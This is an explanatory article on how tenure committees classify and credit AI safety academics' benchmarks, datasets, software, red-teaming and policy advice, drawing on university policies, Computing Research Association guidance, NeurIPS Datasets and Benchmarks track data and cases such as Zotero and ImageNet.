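# Credit for benchmarks, software, evaluations and policy work in academic tenure dossiers

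## How a tenure case is decided and what it means for work to count

Tenure is a permanent academic appointment. US universities usually decide whether to grant it after about six years of probation, and professors who are denied it normally have to leave. They base the decision on a dossier, a file containing the candidate's CV, statements, selected works, other evidence and letters from outside experts. At research universities, published research usually counts most.

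Academics who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, publish papers. Many also build benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks, scored to compare AI systems), release datasets and software, test companies' models for dangerous behaviour, testify to legislatures and advise governments. Whether a university gives credit for this other work depends on its written rules, the people who apply them and how candidates present their dossiers. There is little direct evidence about AI safety academics, and the best-documented cases come from other fields, including history.

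### From probation to the final decision

The usual terms of tenure in the United States come from the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) issued jointly with a national association of colleges. After a probation of no more than seven years, a teacher or researcher holds the post permanently, and the university may end the appointment only for adequate cause, on retirement for age or in an extraordinary financial emergency. Hundreds of colleges and universities have written the statement into their own policies, often word for word, according to *Academic Tenure and Academic Freedom* (1990).

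An assistant professor typically comes up for tenure in the fifth or sixth year, as Physics Today reported in *When tenure fails* (2023). The candidate's department starts the case by assembling the dossier and asking experts elsewhere for external letters, which are confidential assessments of the candidate's work. Syracuse University's *Principles and General Guidelines for Tenure Decisions* calls outside evaluators "an essential feature" of a thorough review, and the choice of evaluators can matter a great deal for unusual work. The department's professors then evaluate the candidate and vote on whether to support the case, as the University at Buffalo's *Policies, Procedures, and Criteria for Faculty Personnel Actions* requires, for example. The department's chair usually adds a separate opinion.

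Next the file goes to the college, a division of the university, such as engineering or arts and sciences, that contains several departments. A committee of professors from across the college reads the file and votes, and the college's dean makes a recommendation. Many universities then repeat the review at the university level, with another committee and the provost, who is the chief academic officer. Colorado State University's *Administrator and Committee Guide for Tenure and Promotion Application* (2025) has a shorter sequence: external letters, a promotion and tenure committee, the department head, the dean and the provost's office.

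Almost all of this is advisory. At the University at Albany, professors vote and an administrator makes a recommendation at every level, but only the president can award tenure, subject to the chancellor's confirmation (*Overview of the Tenure & Promotion Review Process*). At the University of New Hampshire (2025), the Board of Trustees awards tenure on the president's recommendation. The readers change as the file moves up, which is important for a candidate with unconventional work. Colleagues in the department may know what a benchmark is and who uses it, but most members of the college committee will come from other disciplines, and the file eventually has to make sense to a provost who may never have heard of the field.

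Tenure is rarely refused. David Helfand, a former chair of astronomy at Columbia University, told Physics Today that Columbia grants tenure in 96 percent of cases. That figure excludes people who leave before the vote. Over ten years, the physics department at Pennsylvania State University gave tenure to nine professors and refused nobody, but it "gently" urged two others to move on. A 2012 study by Deborah Kaminski and Cheryl Geisler followed 2,966 assistant professors of science and engineering at 14 American universities, and about 64 percent of them were promoted at the same institution, a step that usually coincides with tenure. Much of the selection therefore happens early, through informal advice about how junior professors should spend their time.

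Many countries have no single tenure decision. In Britain, where Parliament legislated in 1988 to end tenure for new appointments, lecturers generally move to an open-ended contract after probation and apply separately for promotion later. Elsewhere a government agency sets the criteria. *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) covers 532 policies on promotion to full professor from 121 countries, 218 of them from government agencies. In the richer countries grouped as the Global North, 89 percent of universities' own policies allowed for some qualitative judgement of research, compared with 34 percent of national policies. The comparison is rough because the sample included only 24 national policies from those countries, but it suggests that candidates with unusual outputs may find it harder to get credit for them where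 the state sets the criteria.

### Research, teaching and service

Nearly every system sorts a professor's work into research, teaching and service. Research is the production of new knowledge, which candidates show mainly through publications and grants. Teaching covers courses and the supervision of students. Service covers most other work, such as committees, peer reviewing, public outreach and advice to government. Of the policies that Lim and colleagues studied, weighted by each country's number of researchers, 97 percent assessed research outputs and 93 percent assessed teaching. Administrative roles, community service and service to the profession each appeared in roughly 57 to 63 percent.

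An activity can appear in a tenure policy and still count for little. Ernest Boyer, then president of the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, complained in *Scholarship Reconsidered* (1990) that colleges praise teaching, research and service but seldom give them equal merit when they judge a professor. He also reported that, in the foundation's surveys of American faculty, the share who strongly agreed that it was hard to get tenure in their department without publishing rose from 21 percent in 1969 to 42 percent in 1989. The complaint is still current. Palissery (2026), in *Modernizing Academic Appointment and Advancement*, summarised a November 2025 meeting of university leaders and noted that universities typically class community-engaged scholarship as service and often undervalue it.

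Artifacts, meaning research products other than papers, don't clearly fit any category in this scheme. In Physics Today, the Yale astrophysicist Meg Urry listed seven things on which most top universities judge a case: publications, citations, teaching evaluations, letters, prizes, invited talks and grant money. Lim and colleagues coded 11 measures of research output, including patents, but had no separate entries for software, datasets or benchmarks. This omission may reflect their coding as much as the policies themselves. Someone still has to decide which category an artifact belongs in, and that decision can matter more than whether the candidate listed it.

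Sean Takats, a historian at George Mason University in Virginia, came up for tenure with a monograph on French history and a long record of work on Zotero, free software that researchers use to collect and cite sources. The university's faculty handbook listed "software and media" among the forms of scholarly achievement. His department backed the case unanimously. The college committee then voted 10 to 2 in favour, largely on the strength of the monograph, as Takats (2013) recounted in *A Digital Humanities Tenure Case, Part 2*. Some committee members doubted that running a software project was research and wanted to treat Zotero as "major service activity".

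The dean disagreed, citing three outside reviewers and concluding that Zotero was a scholarly work because it "makes significant methodological advances" (quoted in Takats 2013, *A Digital Humanities Tenure Case, Part 3*). The provost, the president and the university's board approved the case without incident. So under the same handbook, the dean classed as research what some other readers had classed as service. The result gave Takats limited comfort because the dean had long supported the centre behind Zotero and had since retired, while nine of the committee's twelve members were returning. This is one case, as told by the candidate. A former committee member, commenting online, cautioned against reading too much into the two votes against, because members sometimes cast protest votes when a strong case is sure to pass.

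### Four senses of "count"

Someone who asks whether a benchmark or a testimony "counts" may mean any of four things, each harder to get than the one before it:

1. The work may be listed. The candidate can enter it in the CV or dossier, and nobody has to give it any weight.
2. It may earn credit as service. The committee accepts it as a contribution to the university, the profession or the public, which helps a case at a research university but rarely carries one.
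3. It may earn credit as research. The committee weighs it as evidence of scholarly achievement, next to the papers.
4. It may stand in for papers. The committee will accept fewer papers, or none, because of it.

The dean gave Takats research credit for Zotero. Nobody had to decide whether it could replace publications, because Takats also had the monograph. A few years earlier, Takats had overheard a colleague say that tenure for "something like Zotero" was "unimaginable". In *A Digital Humanities Tenure Case, Part 1*, Takats (2013) conceded that a solid body of traditional scholarship made the case much easier to accept. Even Boyer, who wanted universities to reward a far wider range of work, thought that every professor should first show the capacity to do original research and present the results to colleagues.

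Work that is listed in a dossier but earns no credit can also hurt a candidate's case. Physics Today found that committees sometimes turn down candidates who seem to have spent too much time on such work. The cosmologist Sean Carroll, who was denied tenure at the University of Chicago in 2006, believes that writing a textbook played a part, though he wasn't in the room and admits he doesn't really know the reason. A junior professor who spends two years on a tool therefore risks more than getting no credit for it, since those years could have gone into papers.

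### Boyer's wider "scholarship" and the three tests

Boyer proposed widening the word "scholarship" to cover four kinds of work, in order to get past the quarrel between teaching and research. Discovery is original research. Integration is connecting and interpreting findings across fields. Application is using expert knowledge on consequential problems and learning from the attempt. The fourth kind is teaching, which Boyer regarded as serious intellectual work in itself.

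Application is the category that overlaps most with what universities call service. Boyer regarded sitting on committees, advising student clubs and joining a town council as good citizenship rather than scholarship. For him, service becomes scholarship when it comes directly from the professor's special field and meets the standards of rigour expected of research. He gave shaping public policy as an example. On that reading, a machine-learning professor who shows a ministry how to test AI models for dangerous abilities is doing scholarship.

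The harder problem was how to judge quality. *Boyer's Expanded Definitions of Scholarship* (Glassick, 2000) describes how researchers at the Carnegie Foundation asked 51 funding agencies, 58 directors of scholarly presses and 31 journal editors what they looked for, and drew six standards from the answers: clear goals, adequate preparation, appropriate methods, significant results, effective presentation and reflective critique. These standards help a committee decide how good a piece of scholarship is, but they are less useful for deciding whether an unfamiliar kind of work counts as scholarship.

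Universities often use three tests to decide whether work counts as scholarship: it must be public, open to critical appraisal, and available for other scholars to share and use. These tests are now used alongside Boyer's categories, and Worcester Polytechnic Institute adopted both together, as described in the National Academies' *Rethinking Researcher Assessment and Incentives at U.S. Academic Institutions* (2026). The tests come from Lee Shulman, a later president of the Carnegie Foundation, who was writing about teaching. His 1998 essay *Course Anatomy* asked how a university course could become scholarship, and answered that any scholarship has to meet these three tests. *The Scholarship of Teaching* (Hutchings and Shulman, 1999) restated them and credited the earlier essay.

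The wording of this standard has never quite settled. The 1998 version required only that other scholars be able to use the work. *Taking Learning Seriously* (Shulman, 1999) required that they "begin to use, build upon, and develop" it. A dataset can meet the 1998 version on the day of its release, but it may need years to meet the 1999 one, which may be too long for a candidate in the fifth year of probation.

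The appraisal test is equally flexible. Shulman's 1998 essay first describes scholarship as work "susceptible" to review, then in the next sentence as work that peers have already reviewed. Boise State University applies the stricter test. Its policy adopts all four of Boyer's categories but still expects recognition through peer review.

Zotero does well on any version of Shulman's tests. Mark Sample, a colleague of Takats's in the English department, applied the tests to Zotero in a blog post, *When Does Service Become Scholarship?* (2013), and thought it would take a "willful misapprehension" to deny that Zotero passed.

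### Where AI safety work tends to fall short

The typical outputs of AI safety academics face difficulties at different points. The assessment below is a judgement based on the nature of the outputs, because the tests developed around teaching and the best-known dispute about software concerned a historian.

Benchmarks, datasets and software are usually public and easy to share but harder to appraise. HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark from a group that included researchers at the University of Illinois, measures how well language models resist attempts to extract harmful answers. BeaverTails, a dataset from Peking University, collects questions and answers with human labels for harmfulness. NNsight, a software library from Northeastern University, lets researchers inspect and alter the inner workings of a neural network. Referees can judge a paper about such an artifact without checking every test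 item or reading the code, and later versions of the artifact may get no formal review. University leaders at the meeting that Palissery described made a similar point about databases, dashboards and standards, which often fall outside peer review. Safety work can also be harder to share, because developers may keep test items secret so that models cannot train on them, or withhold hazardous material.

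Technical reports fail the strict form of the appraisal test because their authors or institutions issue them without outside peer review. A well-known example is Stanford University's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which has more than a hundred authors. It easily passes the looser form because anyone can read it, criticise it and build on it.

Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave, often does not meet the requirement that work be public. Andrew White, then a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, was among the outside experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release in 2023. OpenAI published an account of the exercise, but the public could not see everything the testers did. If the company keeps a tester's findings private, other scholars cannot appraise or use them, so the work fails all three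 tests.

Policy work divides in the same way. When the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell testified on AI before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, his testimony went into the public record, where scholars can cite it. Questions from senators, though they may be close, are not expert review. Advice given inside government is harder to credit. Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford became research director of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, and much of what someone in that role writes or decides stays within the government. A tenure committee can confirm that a candidate held such a post but may have no document to read.

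## Finding out what the written rules credit

When Sean Takats came up for tenure, he could cite a line in the faculty handbook that listed software as a form of scholarly achievement. Many candidates have no such rule to cite. *A Positive Environment for Academic ECSE*, a chapter of a 1994 US National Research Council committee report on academic careers in experimental computer science and engineering (ECSE), explains that at universities that had not formally recognised artifacts as scholarship, a senior colleague might have to argue the principle again in every tenure case. A written rule settles that argument in advance, although it often leaves open how much the work is worth.

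### Reading the rules from the top down

It helps to read the rules in order, starting with the university's. University policy sets the headings, the timetable and the minimum standard. A college or school may add its own policy. The department's criteria, if it has any, usually give the detail on which outputs earn credit. The recommendations of disciplinary societies come last, because they aren't binding unless a university or department adopts them.

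At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, the campus policy *Reappointment, Promotion, and Tenure* (2024) ranks below the laws and policies of the regents, who govern the whole university, and below a system-wide administrative statement. Each department writes its own criteria, which the dean and provost must approve. For tenure, the regents require at least "meritorious" work under every heading and "excellent" work in either teaching or scholarship. If the department classes a candidate's advice to government as service, that advice can't earn the required "excellent" rating, however good it is. Departments may add a fourth heading, professional practice, but work under it can't earn that rating either.

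The department's wording also affects later stages of review. When the campus-wide committee at Colorado Springs disagrees with a department or dean, it must base its objection on the department's criteria and the regents' and system's rules. If the department's criteria include a sentence about datasets, it therefore still helps a candidate when the committee members come from nursing or business.

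Lower-level rules normally have to comply with higher-level ones. The UNC School of Data Science and Society's *Appointments, Promotions, and Tenure Manual* (2022), for example, incorporates the University of North Carolina's policies by reference and includes a clause on conflicts between the manual and those policies. A candidate who finds a conflict should assume that the university's rule prevails until the dean's or provost's office confirms otherwise in writing.

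Two units of equal rank can also have different rules, which matters to an AI safety professor who works in both computer science and public policy. The University of Virginia's School of Data Science covers this case in its *SDS Promotion and Tenure Policy for Tenure-Track, Tenured, and Academic General Faculty* (2020, last revised December 2025). A professor on the tenure track in two schools must satisfy the criteria of both and receives a separate vote in each. The schools must agree in a written memorandum on how they will resolve disputes. A policy report could therefore earn research credit in one vote and none in the other.

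Often no rule exists. Alperin, Muñoz Nieves and colleagues (2019), in *How significant are the public dimensions of faculty work*, obtained at least one department-level or school-level promotion and tenure document from 60 of 129 universities in the United States and Canada. At each of the other 69, at least one professor told them that no such document existed. Colorado Springs partly covers this gap by applying the college's or university's guidelines when a department has no written procedures for its evaluation committee. But if no department, college or university rule mentions benchmarks, each reader can decide what a benchmark is, as the readers of Takats's file did with Zotero.

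Rules also change during a candidate's probation. The computer science criteria in Missouri State University's *Department Policy for Reappointment, Tenure, and Promotion* (2025) apply from August 2025 to July 2028, so an assistant professor who started in 2025 would probably come up for tenure after they expire. At Colorado Springs, the dossier for every review up to tenure contains a "Criteria Choice Document", which apparently records which version of the criteria applies to the candidate.

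### The Computing Research Association's advice since 1994

For computing departments, the main disciplinary guidance comes from the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents nearly 300 North American academic departments, laboratories and companies. Its position grew out of the 1994 report, whose committee wanted every experimental computer scientist's CV to include a section on artifacts. The committee also thought that universities undervalued artifacts whose main effect was on practice, and compared making an innovative artifact to proving an important lemma in theoretical work. It did not propose how much an artifact should count, calling that "clearly the prerogative of individual universities".

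The same committee treated work on standards committees, advisory boards and national task forces as service. It also warned that professors who did proprietary consulting under restrictive nondisclosure agreements did so at their own risk when they came up for tenure. Academics who test models privately for AI companies face a similar risk.

Five years later, David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman explained why artifacts should earn research credit in the Computing Research Association's *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. The association's board approved the memo in August 1999. Experimental computer scientists build things and then measure how well they work. Unlike a laboratory instrument, the thing they build contains the idea they are testing, so colleagues who run it can learn more than they would from an article. Because anyone can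 make something new, the memo borrowed a stricter standard from the computer scientist Fred Brooks, which requires researchers to show that their creation is better, for instance because it is faster, solves more problems or does something previously impossible.

A reviewer who follows the memo must connect the candidate's idea to the benefit claimed for it and judge how large and important the effect has been. Widely used software can fail the first test if it contains no new idea. The evidence for both judgments comes mainly from letters by people who know the artifact. Publications are still necessary under the memo, because papers relate an artifact to earlier work and report the measurements.

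In 2015 the Computing Research Association addressed the pressure to publish in quantity. A committee had interviewed more than 75 heads of academic and industry units in autumn 2013, according to the summary in the association's *Best Practice Memos*. It recommended that departments emphasise "a small number of high quality publications or artifacts". This goes further than the 1999 memo because it treats an artifact as equal to a paper. The advice suits people who build things slowly, but it gave departments no way to work out how many papers a good benchmark might replace.

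The current guidance is two documents from a working group that the board convened in 2024. One is a short statement for deans, provosts and presidents, published in July 2025. The other, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), lists "open-source software, datasets, benchmarks" among the high-impact ways of reporting and sharing research. It also lists books, patents and "interdisciplinary artifacts" such as law briefs and museum exhibits. The 1999 memo's examples were chips, circuits, computers, networks, software and robots. An AI safety academic can now cite the field's main association for the claim that a benchmark is a way of sharing research.

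The longer document, *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), followed in September and is written for promotion committees, department chairs and managers. It classifies scholarly contributions as engineering, empirical, methodological or theoretical. A safety benchmark could be methodological if it gives researchers a better way to measure something, or empirical if its results reveal a failure nobody had documented. The candidate still has to explain what the artifact adds to knowledge.

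### Building as research, upkeep as service

The September document discusses artifacts in its section on research. In its section on service, Amato and colleagues placed several activities that often follow from building one:

- managing open-source code and data repositories
- taking part in technical standards bodies
- advising government and non-profit organisations.

The association wanted universities to value this work. It compared running a repository to looking after an archive and called it "an important service to the discipline". But service rarely decides a tenure case at a research university, so this classification puts candidates at a disadvantage. Suppose a professor builds a safety benchmark in one year, then spends three years correcting errors, replacing test items that have leaked into training data and helping other groups to run it. Under the association's scheme, the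 first year's work counts as research and much of the later work counts as service, even if that upkeep is why people still trust the benchmark.

Policy work is divided in a similar way. The July document lists a law brief among the ways to share research, while the September document lists advising a government under service. Neither document explains the distinction, but one plausible reason is that other experts can read and assess a brief. Standards work could fit either category, because Amato and colleagues described it both as service and as a "venue for dissemination".

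For interdisciplinary researchers, the September document recommends that artifacts accepted as excellent research in other fields count as "first-order contributions when appropriate". An AI safety professor who works with lawyers could cite that passage to argue that a policy report deserves research credit, provided that the law professors who read the report agree that it is good research.

### Three computing units compared

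Under the University of Colorado Colorado Springs' *Criteria, Standards and Evidence for Reappointment, Promotion and Tenure* (2020), the computer science department recognises peer-reviewed video games, computer-generated graphics and films in workload, annual evaluations and post-tenure review, but "will not credit such activity towards promotion or tenure". It therefore reserves such projects for tenured professors. An associate professor could earn a good annual evaluation for a game that adds nothing to the case for full professor. The clause doesn't mention benchmarks or research tools, but it shows that neither peer review nor a good annual evaluation guarantees credit at promotion.

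Elsewhere in the same criteria, the department acknowledges that computer science has less traditional outputs, including "the impact of software that is shared with others", but the numerical thresholds count papers and money. A "meritorious" rating in research takes ten refereed publications, at least two of them "significant", and responsibility for $150,000 of outside funding or one significant grant. "Excellent" takes 15 publications, three of them significant, plus $300,000 and a significant grant. Both ratings also require positive external letters. The department calls these conditions sufficient rather than necessary, and outside recognition of a candidate's impact can make up for "minor shortfalls". A widely used safety tool might therefore make up for a few missing publications, but it is unlikely to replace half of them.

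A benchmark may earn more credit through the paper that describes it. The department treats "any paper with at least 30 non-self-citations" as significant, and each further 30 may count as one more ordinary paper. Researchers who use a benchmark normally cite its paper, so a paper with 300 outside citations could add about nine papers to the total. This part of the definition doesn't require refereeing, so a heavily cited technical report might also qualify, but a candidate should ask before relying on this.

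These criteria took effect in July 2020 and kept the games clause from the department's *Reappointment, Promotion and Tenure Document for the Department of Computer Science* (2019). They still cite the association's 1999 memo, and the campus revised its own policy in 2024, so candidates should check for a newer version. The campus policy discourages departments from reducing faculty work to "a strict formula", which a candidate with unusual outputs can cite if a committee only counts papers.

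Swarthmore College, a liberal arts college in Pennsylvania, uses no numbers. Its *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* call peer-reviewed papers "an important component" of a candidate's research and acknowledge that subfields differ in their "other artifacts of scholarly output". The department sends the association's July 2025 statement to the college's tenure committee with each dossier, which shows that the guidelines are recent. The statement says its main purpose is to explain why computer scientists publish at conferences, but it also mentions "datasets" and "benchmarks" to readers from other disciplines. It omits the September document's passage on maintenance as service.

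Under Swarthmore's guidelines, research on computer science education supports a case but "alone is not sufficient for tenure" for full-time faculty. The guidelines have no equivalent sentence about software or datasets, so a candidate who hopes to rely mostly on either would need to ask whether that is enough.

The tenure policy at UVA's School of Data Science comes closest to explicitly giving artifacts research credit. It lists, as typical evidence of excellent research, "demonstrated citation and/or use of algorithms, data, software, workflows" and other outputs besides traditional publications. Chodacki and Lieggi, who work on research data and open-source software at the University of California, cited the school in November 2025 as a model for including datasets in tenure guidelines. The school sets no required number of papers or grants and asks candidates to "make your case" by the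 standards of their own fields. This helps people with unusual records but gives them less certainty than a numerical threshold, such as the 15 at Colorado Springs.

The policy's section on research also encourages "openness", such as depositing code and data in public repositories, and "translation", which includes contributions to public policy and advisory roles. The school doesn't require either. A separate workload policy, UVA School of Data Science's *Faculty Effort Allocation Policy* (2023, revised January 2026), classes "maintaining data resources" and providing "policy interventions" as research and scholarship, which differs from the association's arrangement.

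| Work | Amato and colleagues, both 2025 documents | UVA School of Data Science, tenure and workload policies |
|---|---|---|
| Creating software or datasets | Research | Research |
| Creating benchmarks | Research | Not named |
| Maintaining shared data | Service | Research |
| Standards work | Service, and a venue for dissemination | Research, for standards on openness and reproducibility |
| Advising government | Service | Research, as translation |
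| Writing law briefs | Research | Not named |

UVA's boundary is not strict. The tenure policy also lists public service and work for technical societies under service, and the workload policy gives professors "some leeway" over where to report work that spans categories. Other departments differ on whether the same work can count twice. The University of Maine's *Computer Science Departmental Evaluation Criteria* (2021) allow one activity to contribute to several areas. Colorado Springs makes candidates choose between research and teaching for textbooks, online courses and papers on computing education. If a department allows double credit, a candidate could list a benchmark's upkeep under service and new findings from each release under research.

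### What the surveys measured

Three computing units can't show what is typical. The survey by Alperin and colleagues covered 864 documents from 129 universities and 381 departments, schools and similar units. The team chose universities at random within categories, to include research universities, master's-level universities and undergraduate colleges. It searched the documents for particular words and ideas. Terms related to the public and the community appeared in a large portion of the documents, but mostly in connection with service. Traditional research outputs and citation measures also featured heavily.

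These results are best read as a record of past rules, because the team gathered the documents in 2016 and 2017, and some dated from as early as 2000. The survey is also a weak guide to computing departments, since only 69 of the 381 units came from the physical sciences and mathematics, compared with 187 from the social sciences and humanities.

Lim and colleagues' 2025 worldwide study of promotion to full professor is more recent, though they began collecting policies in 2016. They estimated that 53 percent of policies considered the societal impact of research. Patents appeared in 63 percent and the number of publications in 61 percent. Quantitative measures of research appeared in 92 percent and qualitative measures in 77 percent. They did not count software or datasets separately, so the study can't show how many policies name them. The 53 percent is also not a direct measure of credit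 for policy work, since a university may look for societal impact in published research and still class advice to government as service.

Both teams recorded whether a criterion was present, not how much it mattered. The North American survey counted a university as mentioning a term if it appeared once in a single document. A similar search for "software" would find the word in the Colorado Springs criteria, even though none of that department's thresholds include software. The review *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes* (2018) found that tenure guidelines typically give no explicit weights for research, teaching and service. Most professors nevertheless assume that good teaching and service can't make up for a weak publication record.

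Written weights are more common in the worldwide sample, where 72 percent of policies came with detailed forms and points systems. A candidate at one of those universities can look up how many points an output earns, while professors elsewhere have to guess. *Public engagement* (2022) reports on focus groups in which one faculty member said, "I don't know what public engagement does to my tenure file", and another called such work "icing on the cake".

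### Questions to settle in writing

Spoken assurances are unreliable because chairs and deans change jobs or retire, as Takats's dean did. Amato and colleagues recommended that departments document, in the chair's letter or in their policies, how they will judge interdisciplinary candidates whose field has different norms from the department's. Candidates should ask for this early. Colorado Springs requires the chair to supply the criteria during a new professor's first semester, but by then the candidate has accepted the job and lost most of the power to negotiate.

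Before signing an offer, a candidate should get written answers to these questions:

1. Which university, college and department documents apply, and which version will apply if they change before the tenure review?
2. Does the department class benchmarks, datasets and software as research? If so, can they replace any of the papers it expects, and how many?
3. Where do maintenance, standards work and advice to government belong, and can one project count under two headings?
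4. Will earlier work count? Colorado Springs typically allows up to three years of credit for previous service as a professor elsewhere, but the offer letter must state the amount. Its policy doesn't mention credit for years at an AI company.
5. If two departments or schools share the appointment, whose criteria apply, and who resolves a disagreement?

The mid-term review usually comes in the third or fourth year, while there is still time to write more papers or drop a project. At UVA's School of Data Science, two committees and the dean take part, so the candidate hears from people who will probably judge the final case. Colorado Springs rates each candidate as on track for tenure, not yet on track or not on track. The candidate should ask for written answers to a second set of questions:

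1. Under which heading did the reviewers place each artifact and each policy role, and did any of them disagree?
2. If the candidate keeps producing the same mix of work, will the record be strong enough for tenure? If not, what is missing?
3. Have the criteria changed since the appointment, and does the candidate have a choice between versions?
4. Which disciplinary guidance will the department send to the college committee, and does it name the kinds of work in this dossier?

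## Presenting benchmarks and datasets as research

The main way to earn research credit for a benchmark or dataset is to publish a peer-reviewed paper about it. The paper counts towards numerical thresholds such as those at Colorado Springs and meets even the strict form of Shulman's appraisal test.

A candidate whose department expects journal articles can submit to *Scientific Data*, which specialises in descriptions of datasets. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and the best-known venue for machine learning benchmarks and datasets is a special track at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

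### The NeurIPS track since 2021

NeurIPS, one of the largest and most selective machine learning conferences, created its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 for work that, in its words, "often fell outside traditional algorithmic research papers". The first year's papers went into separate proceedings, so a sceptical reader could easily rank them below main-track papers. The track's papers now appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers, and authors present them at the same conference (NeurIPS, 2026).

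The track grew quickly and became harder to get into. Submissions rose from 987 in 2023 to 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). A NeurIPS list (2024) shows 322 accepted papers for 2023, or about 33 percent of submissions. In 2024 the track accepted 460 papers, which NeurIPS reported as a rate of 25.3 percent, compared with 25.8 percent in the main track. For 2025, *Croissant Baker* (2026), a paper on describing datasets in a standard format, counted 497 accepted papers, which works out to 24.9 percent of submissions. The main track accepted 24.5 percent that year, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

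A candidate with a paper from 2024 or 2025 can therefore tell a college committee that the track was about as selective as the main conference, though the claim would be weaker for 2023. A candidate with a 2026 paper should quote that year's rate, because the track changed both its scope and its reviewing rules that year. Acceptance rates are also a crude guide to quality, since two tracks can reject the same share of papers but receive submissions of different quality. NeurIPS announced that one of its four best papers of 2025 came from the track, which is better evidence that the conference takes this work seriously.

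The NeurIPS organisers made the rules stricter for 2025 so that good datasets would receive "the recognition and scrutiny they deserve", as Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues wrote in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*. Authors had to put their data in a lasting public repository and describe it in Croissant, a format that lets software read a dataset's licence, contents and location. NeurIPS found that more than 80 percent of accepted papers used one of four established platforms.

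Compliance was probably better than it first appears. *Croissant Baker* reports that Croissant files could be retrieved for 426 of the 497 accepted papers and that 72 papers had no public dataset address. But the track also takes papers that introduce no data, such as audits of existing benchmarks. By NeurIPS's count, 84 percent of accepted papers introduced new datasets. The other 80 or so could account for most of the missing addresses.

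In 2026 NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track Evaluations and Datasets. The chairs wanted to treat evaluation as "a scientific object in its own right", and the track's published definition covers user studies, audits and red-teaming methods as well as benchmarks. Authors can now submit a paper whose whole contribution is to show that an existing benchmark fails. A dossier that covers several years may list the track under both names, so the candidate should explain the change in a line of the CV.

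The 2026 NeurIPS reviewer instructions are useful to a tenure committee because they describe what experts in the field look for. Reviewers of a benchmark paper had to judge how rigorously the authors designed the tasks and chose the items, whether another team could rerun the benchmark from the paper, and whether the benchmark fills a real gap. They also had to consider saturation, the point at which the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. A large collection of data did not qualify without an explanation of how to use it, and reviewers had to check which claims the data can support, on what assumptions and with what limits.

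Two of the rules affect AI safety work in particular. NeurIPS lets authors keep a set of test items private, but the public portion must be the paper's main contribution, so a benchmark that has to stay almost entirely secret needs another outlet. Authors may also restrict access to hazardous or sensitive material when the public good requires it, provided that an established procedure gives a wide range of people quick access and will last for many years. An author who personally decides who may see the data would not meet that condition.

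### How much acceptance proves

After the 2025 decisions, 851 authors and 155 reviewers from the track answered a NeurIPS survey. Among the reviewers, 77 percent said the datasets were easy to access and about 10 percent had trouble, mostly with broken links or very large files. Eleven percent judged the datasets from the papers alone.

That figure comes from about 17 people. The track had 2,680 reviewers, so fewer than 6 percent of them answered, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. If 11 percent is nevertheless right, and a paper has three reviewers who act independently, the chance that at least one of them never looked at the data is about 30 percent. The chance that none of them looked is roughly one in 750. Most accepted datasets have probably had at least one expert look at them, though a reviewer who read only ten rows of a file could also count as having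 inspected it.

Fifty-eight percent of authors agreed that the new requirements had made reviewing fairer or more thorough, while 25 percent thought review quality needed to improve. Some in the second group complained that reviewers relied on AI-generated feedback or cared more about new methods than about real-world impact. For 2026, NeurIPS banned the track's reviewers from using language models.

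Reviewers' scores are hard to interpret too. The NeurIPS chairs explained in 2025 that dataset papers tend to get higher and more closely grouped scores than main-track papers, because a dataset is less often "technically incorrect" and its value is more a matter of opinion. They therefore had senior reviewers rank the papers and justify in writing any ranked paper that scored below the dataset track's average of 4.25. A candidate gains little by quoting a score of 4.5 to a committee, which will be misled if it compares that score with one from the main track.

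Until 2026, a further reason for caution was that a famous laboratory's name could influence the result. NeurIPS's 2025 rules for the track provided for single-blind review, in which reviewers know who the authors are. Datasets are often hard to anonymise because the hosting site or collection method reveals the authors. The default is now double-blind review, with an exception for datasets that authors can't anonymise, according to NeurIPS.

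Acceptance of a benchmark paper is good evidence for a tenure committee that specialists found the idea, method and reported results worth publishing. It is weaker evidence that the individual test items are correct, and it can't show whether anyone later used the benchmark, because the decision usually comes before there has been time for much use. NeurIPS has considered asking for a "demonstrated impact" section in papers or in the review form, which suggests that the organisers also see this gap.

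NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and the authors' replies, but keeps the reviewers anonymous. A candidate can include the reviews in the dossier and mark the passages where a reviewer tested the data or asked for corrections. A committee member from another discipline may learn more from two pages of expert criticism than from an acceptance rate.

### ImageNet and the advice Fei-Fei Li received

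People who want universities to reward work on datasets often cite ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li began building at Princeton in 2007 as a new assistant professor. At the time, most computer-vision researchers were trying to improve their algorithms on small collections of pictures. Li wanted millions of images, sorted into thousands of categories.

In her memoir *The Worlds I See* (2023), Fei-Fei Li recalls a senior researcher telling her that she had taken the idea too far with ImageNet, and that a scientist should grow with the field instead of leaping ahead of it. She didn't have tenure, so the advice concerned her career as well as the project. Quartz reported in 2017 that she won none of the federal grants she applied for to fund ImageNet.

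Li and her students went ahead with the dataset and paid people online to check the labels. They described it in a conference paper in 2009, when it held 3.2 million images. A yearly contest based on the dataset began in 2010. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won with a neural network that had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best entry, and much of the field soon switched to that approach. Li had moved to Stanford in 2009 and received tenure there in 2012.

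The dates limit the usefulness of Li's case as a tenure precedent. The Toronto result came in the autumn of 2012, so the experts who wrote letters for her case had probably finished them before anyone knew how important ImageNet would become. They were also judging her many other publications on how computers recognise objects and scenes. ImageNet may have helped a great deal, but the public record doesn't show how much it counted.

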